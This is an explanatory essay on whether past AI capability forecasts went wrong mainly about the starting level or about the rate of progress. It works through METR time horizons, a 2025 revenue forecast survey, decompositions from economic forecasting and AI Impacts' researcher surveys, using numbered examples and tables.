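# Were past AI capability forecasts wrong about the starting level or the rate of progress?

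## What are the starting level and the rate of progress in an AI forecast?

An AI capability forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do at a later date, such as solve a given share of a set of mathematics problems or finish a programming task that would take a person a week. The forecaster has to estimate both the starting level and the rate of progress. The starting level, or baseline, is how capable AI actually is on a given measure on the day of the forecast. The rate of progress is how much that measure rises per month or year.

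A mistake about either the starting level or the rate of progress will make a forecast wrong, and recent forecasts have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. AI experts had underestimated progress, and the general public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions) had underestimated it by more. Company leaders had been a little too optimistic. Todd reviewed his own numbers and concluded that he had underestimated the rate of progress. A forecaster who got the rate right but thought AI was much weaker than it already was would also have made predictions that were too low.

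### Measuring what AI can do now

Researchers mostly measure AI with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which they score AI systems, usually by the percentage solved. Plotted over time, the best score to date forms a staircase that stays flat until a new model beats the record and then steps up. In *The Task Horizon*, Poleg draws such a staircase from the results of 26 models. Forecasters usually take the highest score so far as their starting level.

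The highest published result can be below the true level of AI capability, because testing takes time and nobody tests every model. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI handles long tasks, warns that its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is not a complete record of the most capable models. One evaluation typically takes at least a week or two, and METR skips some releases. A published figure is a stale baseline if better systems have already passed it. Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into tools, prompts and computing budget to get a model's best performance.

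Another drawback of percentages is that they stop at 100. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, point out that models are reaching the top of individual benchmarks faster and faster, which leaves no common scale for comparing GPT-2 (2019) with the models of 2025. They propose the time horizon instead, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length here means the time the task takes human experts.

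To find the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time, the researchers first paid skilled programmers and other specialists to do most of the tasks and timed them. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person about three seconds, while speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so the researchers fitted a falling curve to each agent's results and read off the task length at which it crosses 50%. For o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, that was about 110 minutes.

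Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the time horizon doesn't describe how long the AI works. It also doesn't mean the AI has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was around 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

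A starting level is also always a level on a particular measure. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its method, reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software work. The level also depends on which people the AI is compared with. When Kwa and colleagues compared people fixing the same problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The estimates are also uncertain. METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the end of 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty.

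AI's current level has become harder to measure as models have improved. By May 2026, METR was marking any time horizon above 16 hours as unreliable because it lacked long enough tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, included far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One of the open-ended tasks was to design new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, though the same update showed continued exponential gains on some other capabilities. Forecasters would have very different estimates of AI's level that month depending on whether they started from the test-design result or the coding results.

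### The forms a forecast takes

Some forecasts predict a score by a given date. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted that the best 50% time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Others give a date for a milestone, or a probability that it will arrive by some date. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, does both for a milestone it calls the Superhuman AI Researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most bullish of its forecasters had given the milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and that by November 2026 all of them thought it likely to arrive during 2027. A fitted trend line shows the level and the rate most explicitly. The forecaster plots past results, draws the line that fits them best and extends it into the future. The level is the line's height today, and the rate is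 its slope.

The other forms of forecast often leave the starting level and the rate of progress unstated. A forecast of "80% on this benchmark by December" might be based on a careful look at current scores and a measured trend, or on a hunch.

### No change and constant trend

Two simple forecasts help to separate the starting level from the rate of progress. The no-change forecast repeats the latest figure for every future date, so it needs only a starting level. Even so, *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple methods, cites a finding that half of the forecasts across several businesses did no better than this. The constant-trend forecast starts from the latest figure and assumes progress continues at the recent rate, so it needs both a starting level and a rate.

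Forecasting courses call these zeroth-order and first-order forecasts. The course notes *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting* give one case where forecasting no change works well and one where it fails badly. It works well for US deportations, which numbered 332,227 in 2016 and 337,287 in 2018. It fails for the early spread of Covid-19. In February 2020 most people would have agreed that case numbers were going to rise, yet they still expected the world in late March to look much as it did in mid-February. Extending a line through the recent case counts would have given them a better forecast.

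That line would have needed the right scale. Covid cases were multiplying, so a plot of the raw counts curved upward, while a plot of their logarithm, on which each doubling takes up the same distance, was much closer to straight. A rate of progress makes sense only on a scale where steady progress is a straight line. For time horizons, the natural unit is the doubling time, which is how long the horizon takes to double. Percentage scores need some stretching near the ends, because a rise from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of a system's failures, while a rise from 89% to 99% removes ten-elevenths of them.

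Even doublings of the time horizon may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that getting from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold gain. A forecaster who measured the rate of progress over the first range would overestimate progress over the second.

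Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* how she reached her forecast of a 24-hour horizon, which is close to a pure constant-trend forecast. The best measured horizon in January was about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by December. She then raised the figure because the recent pace might have been faster than the long-run one. A no-change forecast would have stayed at five hours and been wrong within weeks, because in February METR estimated the next Claude model's horizon at about 12 hours.

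A steady rate of progress can also change. According to the course notes, the computation used in the largest AI experiments grew about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2018. At that pace, it would have reached the limit of the world's entire hardware budget within six or seven years. But between one year's lecture and the next, the largest amount of computation used in an experiment only doubled.

Levels and rates are also less useful when AI cannot yet do a task at all, because the score and the measured rate are both at or near zero. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already does with some minimal competence, but a poor one for everything else. His evidence is a 2016 magazine table of what AI could and couldn't do, which omits programming, mathematics and image generation. Nobody would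 have predicted the systems of 2025 by extending the abilities in that table. For tasks that AI cannot yet do, Erdil would reason from how hard the task is and what resources the human brain needs to do it. His objection has less force for forecasts about benchmarks on which AI already scores above zero.

### One forecast, two views of the world

Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, are asked to predict the best AI system's 50% time horizon a year from now. Both answer 16 hours. Ana believes today's best system has a horizon of 4 hours and that horizons double every six months, so she expects 8 hours by midyear and 16 by the end. Ben believes today's horizon is only 1 hour but doubles every three months, so he expects 2 hours after the first quarter, then 4, 8 and 16.

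The two forecasters give the same answer but disagree by a factor of four about the starting level and by a factor of two about the rate of progress. A record of their answers would show neither disagreement.

### The finish line

A forecast of a date needs a third quantity, the finish line, which is the level AI must reach for the milestone to count as achieved. Kwa and colleagues reported a level of 110 minutes for o3, a rate of one doubling about every seven months, and a finish line of a one-month horizon, which they counted as 167 working hours because people can't work around the clock. Getting from 110 minutes to 167 hours at that rate takes about six and a half doublings, or a little under four years, which gives a date of early 2029. Their central estimate was mid-2029. At least part of the difference comes from the starting level, because they extended a line fitted to all the models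 since 2019, and o3 was above that line.

Changing the threshold for success changes the forecast date, even if views about AI stay the same. In the same study, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. Someone who required 80% reliability would therefore have had to wait another two to two and a half doublings, well over a year, to reach the same horizon.

Many forecasts have endpoints that are vaguer than a number of hours. Lifland and colleagues set theirs roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Two people could watch the same company and disagree about whether it had reached that point. Very long time horizons are also ambiguous. METR notes that a three-year horizon could mean completing a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or entirely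 alone, and that its tasks cannot distinguish between the two.

### Why it matters which one is wrong

Now suppose Ana is right about the starting level and Ben is right about the rate of progress, so the true horizon is 4 hours today and doubles every three months.

| | True course | Ana (rate too slow) | Ben (level too low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 hours | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| In 6 months | 16 hours | 8 hours | 4 hours |
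| In 12 months | 64 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| In 24 months | 1,024 hours | 64 hours | 256 hours |
| Horizon reaches 64 hours | month 12 | month 24 | month 18 |
| Horizon reaches 1,024 hours | month 24 | month 48 | month 30 |

Ben's forecast is too low by a factor of four at every date and six months late for every milestone. Ana's is correct at the start and gets steadily worse. It is more accurate than Ben's for the first year, equally wrong at twelve months, and too low by a factor of sixteen after two years. An error in level shifts a forecast by a fixed amount, while an error in rate grows with time. Ben could fix his forecast by looking up the current record. If Ana did the same every year, her forecast would still fall too low after each update because her rate would still be wrong.

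METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) says that even a tenfold error in its absolute measurements would change the arrival time of a capability by only about two years. A tenfold error is about 3.3 doublings, which take about 23 months at seven months each. A much smaller error in the rate can shift the arrival time nearly as much. If horizons had doubled every four months instead of every seven, the six and a half doublings to a one-month horizon would have taken about 26 months instead of 46.

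On this measure, the rate is better known than the starting level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task is harder or easier than its label, all the models' horizons shift together, which raises or lowers the trend line without changing its slope.

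An error mainly in the long tasks does change the slope of the trend line, because only the newest models can do those tasks. When METR wrote its January 2026 note, most of its longer tasks had estimated times rather than human timings. One of its researchers warned that a consistent bias in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025. ErnestScribbler also worries that more skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data to check this.

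## How can a missed forecast be split into the two errors?

On a scale where steady progress is a straight line, a forecast misses by the sum of its level error and its rate error. The outcome is the true starting level plus the true rate multiplied by the time that passes. The forecast is the assumed level plus the assumed rate multiplied by the same time. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome gives:

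error = (true level − assumed level) + (true rate − assumed rate) × lead time

A positive error means the forecast was too low. The lead time is the time from the forecast date to the target date. Forecasters usually call this the horizon, which is unrelated to an AI system's time horizon. The true rate is the average rate over the lead time, so it includes any sudden jumps.

Errors in time-horizon forecasts should be measured in doublings. In the example of Ana and Ben, Ben's forecast was two doublings too low at every date. Ana's was one doubling too low after six months, two after a year and four after two years.

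### Why the scale matters

Suppose a forecaster believes that a quantity stands at 10 and will double in a year, and predicts 20. In fact it stands at 15 and triples to 45, so the forecast is 25 too low. Correcting only the starting level would raise the prediction to 30, and so would correcting only the growth, so each error alone accounts for 10 of the shortfall. The remaining 5 is a mixed term, the product of the two errors, and can't be attributed to either one alone.

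Comparing raw gains leaves the mixed term inside the growth error. The level was 5 too low and the predicted gain was 20 too small (10 instead of 30), so this method attributes 80% of the total miss of 25 to growth, even though part of the gain error comes from applying the growth to too small a base. Ratios treat the two errors alike. The true level and the true growth factor were each 1.5 times the assumed value, so the outcome was 2.25 times the forecast. Logarithms turn that multiplication into addition, so each error accounts for exactly half of the miss.

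Percentage scores have a similar problem, because the same improvement adds fewer points near 100%. Imagine a forecaster who thinks the best AI system solves 20% of a benchmark and predicts 50% in a year. The best system actually solves 50% already, and a year later the record is 90%. In odds (successes divided by failures), the forecaster expected a fourfold rise, from 1/4 to 1, while the true rise was ninefold, from 1 to 9. Correcting only the level would have raised the forecast to 80%, and correcting only the rate would have raised it to 69%. Those gains of 30 and 19 points add up to 49, but the forecast missed by only 40.

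On the odds scale, the two errors multiply to give the total miss. The outcome's odds were nine times the forecast's, with a factor of 4 from the error in the level and 2.25 from the error in the rate. In log-odds, the level accounts for 63% of the miss and the rate for 37%.

Even on a well-chosen scale, progress follows a straight line only for a while. In early 2020, Covid cases were doubling about every 4.5 days, and *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting* points out that extending a straight line on a logarithmic plot would have predicted that the whole world would be infected within four months. When the trend bends, the two errors still add up to the total error, but the true rate is then an average of different speeds and depends on the lead time.

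### When the two errors are equal

If both errors push the forecast in the same direction, they contribute equally to the miss when the lead time equals the level error divided by the rate error. The level error contributes more at shorter lead times, and the rate error contributes more at longer ones.

Suppose a forecaster understates the starting level by one doubling and assumes that the measure doubles every 7 months when it really doubles every 4. The true rate is 1/4 of a doubling a month and the assumed rate is 1/7, so the forecast falls a further 3/28 of a doubling behind each month. The rate error reaches one doubling after 28/3 months, or a little over nine.

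| Lead time | Level error (doublings) | Rate error (doublings) | Level's share | Forecast too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 0.3 | 76% | 2.5 |
| 6 months | 1 | 0.6 | 61% | 3.1 |
| 9.3 months | 1 | 1.0 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 12 months | 1 | 1.3 | 44% | 4.9 |
| 24 months | 1 | 2.6 | 28% | 11.9 |

If a measure doubles every four months, a forecaster who starts from a four-month-old figure understates the level by one doubling. If the forecaster also assumes a doubling every seven months, the rate error equals the level error after two and a third times the age of the starting figure. A two-month-old figure would therefore be the larger error for a bit less than five months. The level error stays larger for longer when the assumed rate is more accurate. If the forecaster had assumed a doubling every five months, a four-month-old figure would have been the larger error for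 the first 20 months.

If the errors in level and rate have opposite effects on the forecast, they cancel at one point in time. A forecaster who overstated the level by one doubling and assumed too slow a rate, with a doubling every 7 months, might be too high at first, correct at nine months and too low after that. Anyone who checked only the nine-month forecast would wrongly conclude that both the level and the rate were right.

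### Forecasts of dates

For a milestone, the forecaster predicts a wait:

wait = (finish line − level) / rate

A third forecaster, Cleo, makes both mistakes. Like Ben, she thinks today's horizon is 1 hour, and like Ana, she thinks it doubles every six months. She therefore expects a 64-hour horizon after six doublings, or 36 months. The true horizon starts at 4 hours and doubles every three months, so it reaches 64 hours after four doublings, or 12 months. Her forecast is two years too late.

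Correcting Cleo's level first would shorten her predicted wait by 12 months, and then correcting her rate would shorten it by another 12. In the other order, the rate correction would remove 18 months and the level correction only 6. The mixed term appears again because each extra doubling adds more time when doublings are slow. Expressing the errors as ratios removes it. Cleo's predicted wait is three times as long as the actual one because she expected 1.5 times as many doublings (six instead of four) and expected each to take twice as long.

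The level error matters less for more distant milestones. For a horizon of 1,024 hours, Cleo counts ten doublings instead of the actual eight, so her level error makes the wait only 1.25 times as long, while her rate error still doubles it.

A mistake about what a milestone requires has the same effect on the forecast date as a mistake about the starting level. Cleo's forecast would have been just as late if she had known today's horizon but thought the milestone required 256 hours instead of 64. When a milestone is loosely defined, a late forecast could mean that the forecaster underrated current AI or overestimated what the milestone requires.

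### AI company revenue in 2025

A forecast of AI companies' revenue illustrates the split. In a public survey about AI in 2025, the median respondent predicted that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be $16 billion at the end of the year. (Annualized revenue is what a company would earn over a full year at its current pace of sales.) According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, the actual figure was $30.4 billion, or 1.9 times the forecast.

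The survey gave respondents a revenue baseline of $4.7 billion, based on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the total for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, with $5.5 billion from OpenAI and $0.9 billion from Anthropic, so the starting level was too low by a factor of 1.36. The forecast of $16 billion implied that revenue would grow to 3.4 times the baseline. It actually grew to 4.75 times its starting level, so the growth forecast was too low by a factor of 1.40. Multiplying the two factors gives a total error of 1.9 times. On a logarithmic scale, the starting level accounts for 48% of the miss and growth for 52%.

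Splitting the error in dollars would have given a very different result. The baseline was $1.7 billion too low and the predicted increase was $12.7 billion too small, so the growth error would account for 88% of the miss.

Epoch AI considered the old baseline but concluded that growth was the main reason for the miss. Some respondents had written explanations of their forecasts, and many of these extrapolated growth of two to three times a year. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, far below $30.4 billion. On this reading, a correct baseline would have closed only 28% of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

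The two readings differ because they assume different growth rates. Growth of two to three times from $4.7 billion gives $9 billion to $14 billion, which is below the median forecast. Respondents who expected revenue to triple and answered $16 billion must have started from about $5.3 billion, which is closer to the true starting level than the survey's figure.

Some respondents may have known that the $4.7 billion baseline was from August, which would also reconcile the numbers. They would then have been forecasting 16 months of growth instead of 12. Growth of 3.4 times in 16 months is about 2.5 times a year, in the middle of the range Epoch AI found. Steady growth at that rate gives $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, so these respondents would have made no level error.

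| What respondents had in mind | Assumed level at the end of 2024 | Assumed growth in 2025 | Level's share of the miss | Growth's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The survey's $4.7 billion as a current figure | $4.7 billion | 3.4 times | 48% | 52% |
| Revenue tripling in a year | $5.3 billion | 3 times | 28% | 72% |
| $4.7 billion as an August figure | $6.4 billion | 2.5 times | 0% | 100% |

Growth accounts for at least half of the miss in every row, so Epoch AI's conclusion holds, but the size of the level error depends on which revenue figure respondents had in mind. There is little evidence on this, because only 33 people explained their revenue forecasts and 22 of the explanations were too vague to show whether they meant annualized revenue. Two respondents were clearly predicting the total for the year, which would be lower than annualized revenue at year-end even if they had judged both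 the level and the growth correctly.

### Why the split is often uncertain

Forecasters rarely state the level they start from. Zarnowitz (1967) faced this problem in *Summary Measures and Types of Error*, when he split the errors in eight sets of forecasts of the US economy into an error about the current position and an error about the coming change. Some forecasters had not published an estimate of the current position, so he reconstructed one, for example by adding the average yearly change to the last known figure. He thought the results reasonable but acknowledged that nobody could prove them right or wrong.

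People forecasting the same AI benchmark may start from different baselines. The 2025 survey's organizers updated its reference figures several weeks after releasing it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Epoch AI found that some respondents with slower forecasts seemed to be reasoning from an old record of 55%, although o3 had already reached about 72%. The median forecast then combines people who knew the current level with people who did not, and dividing it by either baseline gives a rate of progress that may not match what any respondent expected.

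The true level may also become clear only later. Tessier and Armstrong (2015), in *Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change*, describe how the US Department of Commerce first estimated the lodging industry's 1968 sales at $7.3 billion, then revised the figure to $7.6 billion, $7.1 billion and finally, in 1971, $6.5 billion. A forecaster who started from the first figure could not have known it was too high. Revisions to gross national product were about as large as typical forecast errors. Cole (1969), in *Data Errors and Forecasting Accuracy*, found that the preliminary figures for 1953 to 1963 were on average $11 billion below the revised ones, while Zarnowitz put the average error of forecasts a year ahead at $9 billion to $10 billion.

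An error in the baseline may or may not show up in a forecaster's record, depending on how the outcome is measured. Cole shows that if preliminary figures are always too low by the same amount, the bias can cancel when analysts use them as both the baseline and the outcome. It remains when they compare a forecast based on preliminary figures with a revised outcome. The AI survey had a mismatch of this kind on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The baseline of about 24% for o3 came from OpenAI's own testing, but the outcome was based on Epoch AI's tests, where o3 scored nearer 19% at best.

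An error in the latest figure can also distort the estimated rate. One of the simple methods that Cole tested adds the most recent yearly change to the latest figure. If that figure is $1 billion too low and the one before it is correct, the measured change is also $1 billion too low, and the forecast for next year is $2 billion too low. Averaging the change over more years reduces this effect, but the effect grows as the forecast looks further ahead. If the change is averaged over five years, a forecast five years ahead is still $2 billion too low. Half of that miss would look like a rate error, although all of it comes from one wrong figure.

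Finally, a baseline is stale when it leaves out growth that has already happened. Between August and December 2024, the combined revenue in the survey question rose by a factor of 1.36. Whether this growth belongs to the level or the rate depends on when the forecast starts. The cleanest convention is to start on the day the forecaster answered, so that progress before that day counts toward the level and progress after it counts toward the rate. A forecaster with a stale baseline can then avoid a level error by extending the trend from the old figure to that day.

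### How much the starting level matters in economics

Economic forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s suggest that level errors are usually smaller than errors about future change, but still substantial. Zarnowitz found that errors about the current level of GNP were a quarter to a third as large as the errors in the forecasts. For industrial production, they ranged from an eighth to more than half as large.

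Those ratios overstate how much a perfect baseline would have improved the forecasts, because the two errors sometimes offset each other. GNP forecasts missed by about $10 billion on average and the predicted changes by a little over $8 billion, a difference of 18%. One set of forecasts was $4.8 billion too low on average, with $2.5 billion of the error from the starting level and $2.3 billion from the predicted change. Another set put the starting level $1.2 billion too low and the change $3 billion too high, so it was $1.8 billion too high overall.

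Cole measured more directly how much error a poor baseline adds by making the same simple projections from preliminary and revised GNP data. The preliminary data made the typical error 12% to 38% larger, depending on the method. According to Tessier and Armstrong, Cole attributed 40% of the error in one-year GNP forecasts to the starting level, and Zarnowitz attributed about 20%.

Their own study tested whether a better estimate of the starting level makes forecasts more accurate. They took forecasts of US lodging sales for 1965 to 1970 and replaced the official estimate of current sales with the average of that estimate and one from a statistical model. With one method of predicting change, this cut the average error of one-year forecasts from 15.9% to 7.2% but left the error of four-year forecasts at 14.4%, as the formula predicts if rate errors accumulate. With another method, the better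 estimate of the starting level still helped after four years, cutting the error from 8.3% to 5.7%. The study covers a single industry and had only four forecasts that far ahead, so it is weak evidence about whether the starting level matters less for longer forecasts.

GNP grew by a few percent a year, while AI companies' revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025. When growth is faster, a baseline of the same age is further out of date, and errors about the rate can be larger. The split between the two errors found for GNP is therefore a poor guide to the split for AI.

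### Why the standard statistical split answers a different question

Statisticians have a well-known way to break up forecast errors, which the econometrician Henri Theil introduced. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, present a version that begins by plotting many outcomes against the forecasts for them and fitting a straight line. If β is the slope of that line and ρ is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, then

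mean squared error = (average error)² + (1 − β)² × variance of forecasts + (1 − ρ²) × variance of outcomes

The average error, or bias, is how far the forecasts are too high or too low overall. The term with β measures errors that change with the size of the forecast, such as being too low about high values and too high about low ones. The term with ρ is the scatter that no straight-line correction could remove. For one set of GNP forecasts, Mincer and Zarnowitz attributed 39% of the squared error to bias, 5% to the slope and 55% to scatter.

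Textbooks and software also use another version, which compares the variation in the forecasts with the variation in the outcomes. The Economics Network's *Forecast Evaluation using Theil's Inequality Coefficients* shows that the two versions can give very different results. When a series alternates between −1 and 1 and a forecaster predicts zero almost every time, the alternative version attributes 96% of the error to the forecasts' lack of variation, while the fitted-line version attributes only 9% to the slope. The Economics Network notes that the literature prefers the fitted line, since even the best possible forecast of a noisy series should vary less than the series does.

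Theil's bias can come from an error in either the starting level or the rate of progress. His slope describes how outcomes relate to forecasts, not how capabilities progress over time. For example, two forecasters might each make a one-year forecast every January. One always starts one doubling too low, and the other always expects one doubling a year too few. Both forecasts are one doubling too low every time, so both have pure bias in Theil's terms. The method also needs a series of forecasts, and most AI questions have only one outcome.

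Forecasts for several dates can separate the level error from the rate error. On a plot of error against lead time, the line's height at zero is the level error and its slope is the rate error. Forecasts for several dates can also reveal the level and rate a forecaster assumed, even before any outcome is known. Ana and Ben both predicted a 16-hour horizon in a year, but for six months ahead Ana would have said 8 hours and Ben 4. Ana therefore expects one doubling in the second half of the year, and Ben expects two. If each assumes a steady rate, Ana's implied starting level is 4 hours and Ben's is 1 hour.

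### Jumps after the forecast date

Research on failed economic forecasts can give the impression that levels matter more than rates. Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, list nine types of mistake. A forecasting model has fixed terms such as averages and trends, variables such as prices, and random errors. The forecaster can specify any of these three parts wrongly or estimate it badly, or it can change without warning. Clements and Hendry conclude that the most damaging mistake is to miss a location shift, a change in a variable's average value. Hendry (2000) reaches a similar conclusion with a classification of errors that doesn't depend on any particular model.

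Clements and Hendry illustrate this with simulated data. They made very large changes to how two variables respond to each other but kept their long-run averages the same, and the graph looked almost identical to the original. When they shifted only the averages, by a far smaller amount, the change was obvious. Their real-world example is the UK money supply. After 1984, banks could pay interest on ordinary accounts, and people held much more money in them. A model that had worked for almost a decade kept predicting that the inflation-adjusted money supply would fall while it was rising at its fastest rate on record.

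But a location shift differs from an error about the starting level. Forecasters of the money supply could have known its current value exactly and still missed the rise that followed. In the split between level and rate, a jump after the forecast date counts toward the rate because it raises average growth over the period. Clements and Hendry also include unexpected changes in trend among the serious causes of failure, and they say that an intercept correction, which shifts a model's forecasts to match recent data, works similarly for changes in averages and changes in growth. They treat a mistaken starting figure as a temporary shift that disappears once someone corrects the data.

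Whether a jump in scores causes a rate error or a level error can therefore depend on when the forecast was made. The announcement of o3 in December 2024 raised the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. A forecaster who expected slow progress would have made a rate error if they forecast the day before the announcement, but a level error if they made the same forecast a week later without having heard the news.

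### Misjudged trends and chance

A rate error can itself come from a wrong estimate of the trend or from events that nobody could have predicted. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, separate the two for technologies whose costs fall over time. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The forecaster estimates the constant rate from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years from the current cost. Measured in units of the estimated size of a typical yearly shock, the expected squared error is

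(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from the accumulated shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the true rate. The τ²/m term comes from the error in the estimated rate. It grows faster as the forecast horizon lengthens, and the two terms are equal when τ equals m, meaning the horizon is as long as the period the data cover. With five yearly changes, the error in the rate contributes a sixth of the expected squared error one year ahead, half after five years and two-thirds after ten. The factor at the front is there because the forecaster must also estimate the size of the shocks, and it is close to 1 when there are plenty of data.

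The formula contains no level error, because Farmer and Lafond assume that the forecaster knows the current cost. An independent mistake about the level would add the same amount to the squared error at every lead time. Their model treats progress as a series of shocks around a steady trend, and they tested it by making thousands of forecasts from past data on 53 technologies. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for the tendency of good and bad years to come in runs, the errors grew with lead time much as the model predicted.

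They also found that faster-improving technologies tend to have larger shocks. Transistor costs fell by an average of 0.50 a year in natural-logarithm units, with typical shocks of 0.24. DNA sequencing costs fell by an average of 0.84 a year, with typical shocks of 0.83, so a single year could easily bring no progress or twice the usual amount.

If the survey respondents took $4.7 billion as the current figure, their growth error for AI company revenue was 0.33 on the same scale. This is somewhat more than a typical yearly shock to transistor costs and less than half of one to DNA sequencing costs. AI company revenue may vary more or less from year to year than either of those costs. Still, although growth was the larger part of the respondents' miss, a gap of that size in one year is weak evidence that they had misjudged the long-run trend.

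## Did surveyed AI researchers know what AI could already do?

Many surveyed researchers did not know what AI could already do, at least in 2022. That year's survey was one of four that Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, has run among people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. The others took place in 2016, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method. The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and more than 1,000 in December 2024.

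Many of the questions are about when AI will reach a milestone. As with Ana's and Ben's forecasts, a reader can't tell from the answer alone how capable the respondent thought AI already was.

Milestones that AI has already met are the exception, because they require no further progress and so the rate of progress doesn't matter. A respondent who still gives a date years away must have underrated current AI or thought the milestone required more than it did.

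### How the answers become a single year

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, in which each respondent answered questions about four of 39 tasks. This gave about 250 estimates per task. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it in less than a year if it chose to. The questions in the other surveys were almost identical.

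Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of success would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the probability of success within 10, 20 and 50 years. People in the second group could not say that AI could already do a task, only that it was 100% likely to succeed within ten years.

Either way, each person supplied three points linking a year to a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the three points, using the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i's curve gives for success within t years, the combined forecast of n people is the average

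F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

and the headline year is the one in which F(t) reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgment calls.

Averaging forecasts can hide that some respondents know what AI can already do. Suppose 30% of respondents know that AI can already do a task, while the rest expect it to take years. The combined probability curve starts at 30% and doesn't reach 50% until the others' curve reaches about 29%. The headline year, when the combined curve reaches 50%, is therefore still in the future.

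Some works raise a different concern, about who takes part in the surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. This bias would make the forecasts too early, so it can't explain dates that turned out too late. AI Impacts found a bias in the other direction. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and in 2023 they expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than other respondents did.

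### Milestones that AI had already met

Grace kept the same list of milestones from survey to survey, even after AI had met some of them. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay by Scott Alexander in the magazine *Asterisk*, compared the 2016 and 2022 forecasts with the dates AI met each milestone. By Alexander's grading, AI had met nine milestones by 2023 that the 2022 respondents had expected it to meet later.

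| Milestone | First met | 2016 median | 2022 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Group previously unknown objects into classes | 2021 | 2020.5 | 2025 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Learn to sort lists much longer than those in training | 2022 | 2021 | 2027 |
| Answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2021 | 2026.5 |
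| Do the same for open-ended factual questions | 2022 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |

AI had met the poker, object-grouping and Python milestones before the 2022 survey began. Respondents could have answered zero years, and a few did. But the median answers were three to five years, so fewer than half of the people asked about each task could have thought AI could already do it.

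The poker case is fairly secure. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat a group of players that included a World Series champion, and all three judges who graded the milestone agreed that this met it. A strict reader could object that Pluribus never won a tournament. The Python case is also strong, since the question's example, quicksort, is a textbook algorithm. Someone could still argue that a model that has seen many copies of quicksort is only repeating it. Object grouping is the most open to dispute, because whether an object counts as "previously unknown" depends on what was in the training data.

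Alexander's tables show how uncertain these judgments can be. In his table for the 2016 survey, he credits AI with turning video into a 3D scene in 2021 and with transcribing speech as well as a person in 2022. In his table for the 2022 survey, he lists both as unmet. If AI had met them, the 2022 respondents' dates for these milestones were also too late, since the median for each was 2027.

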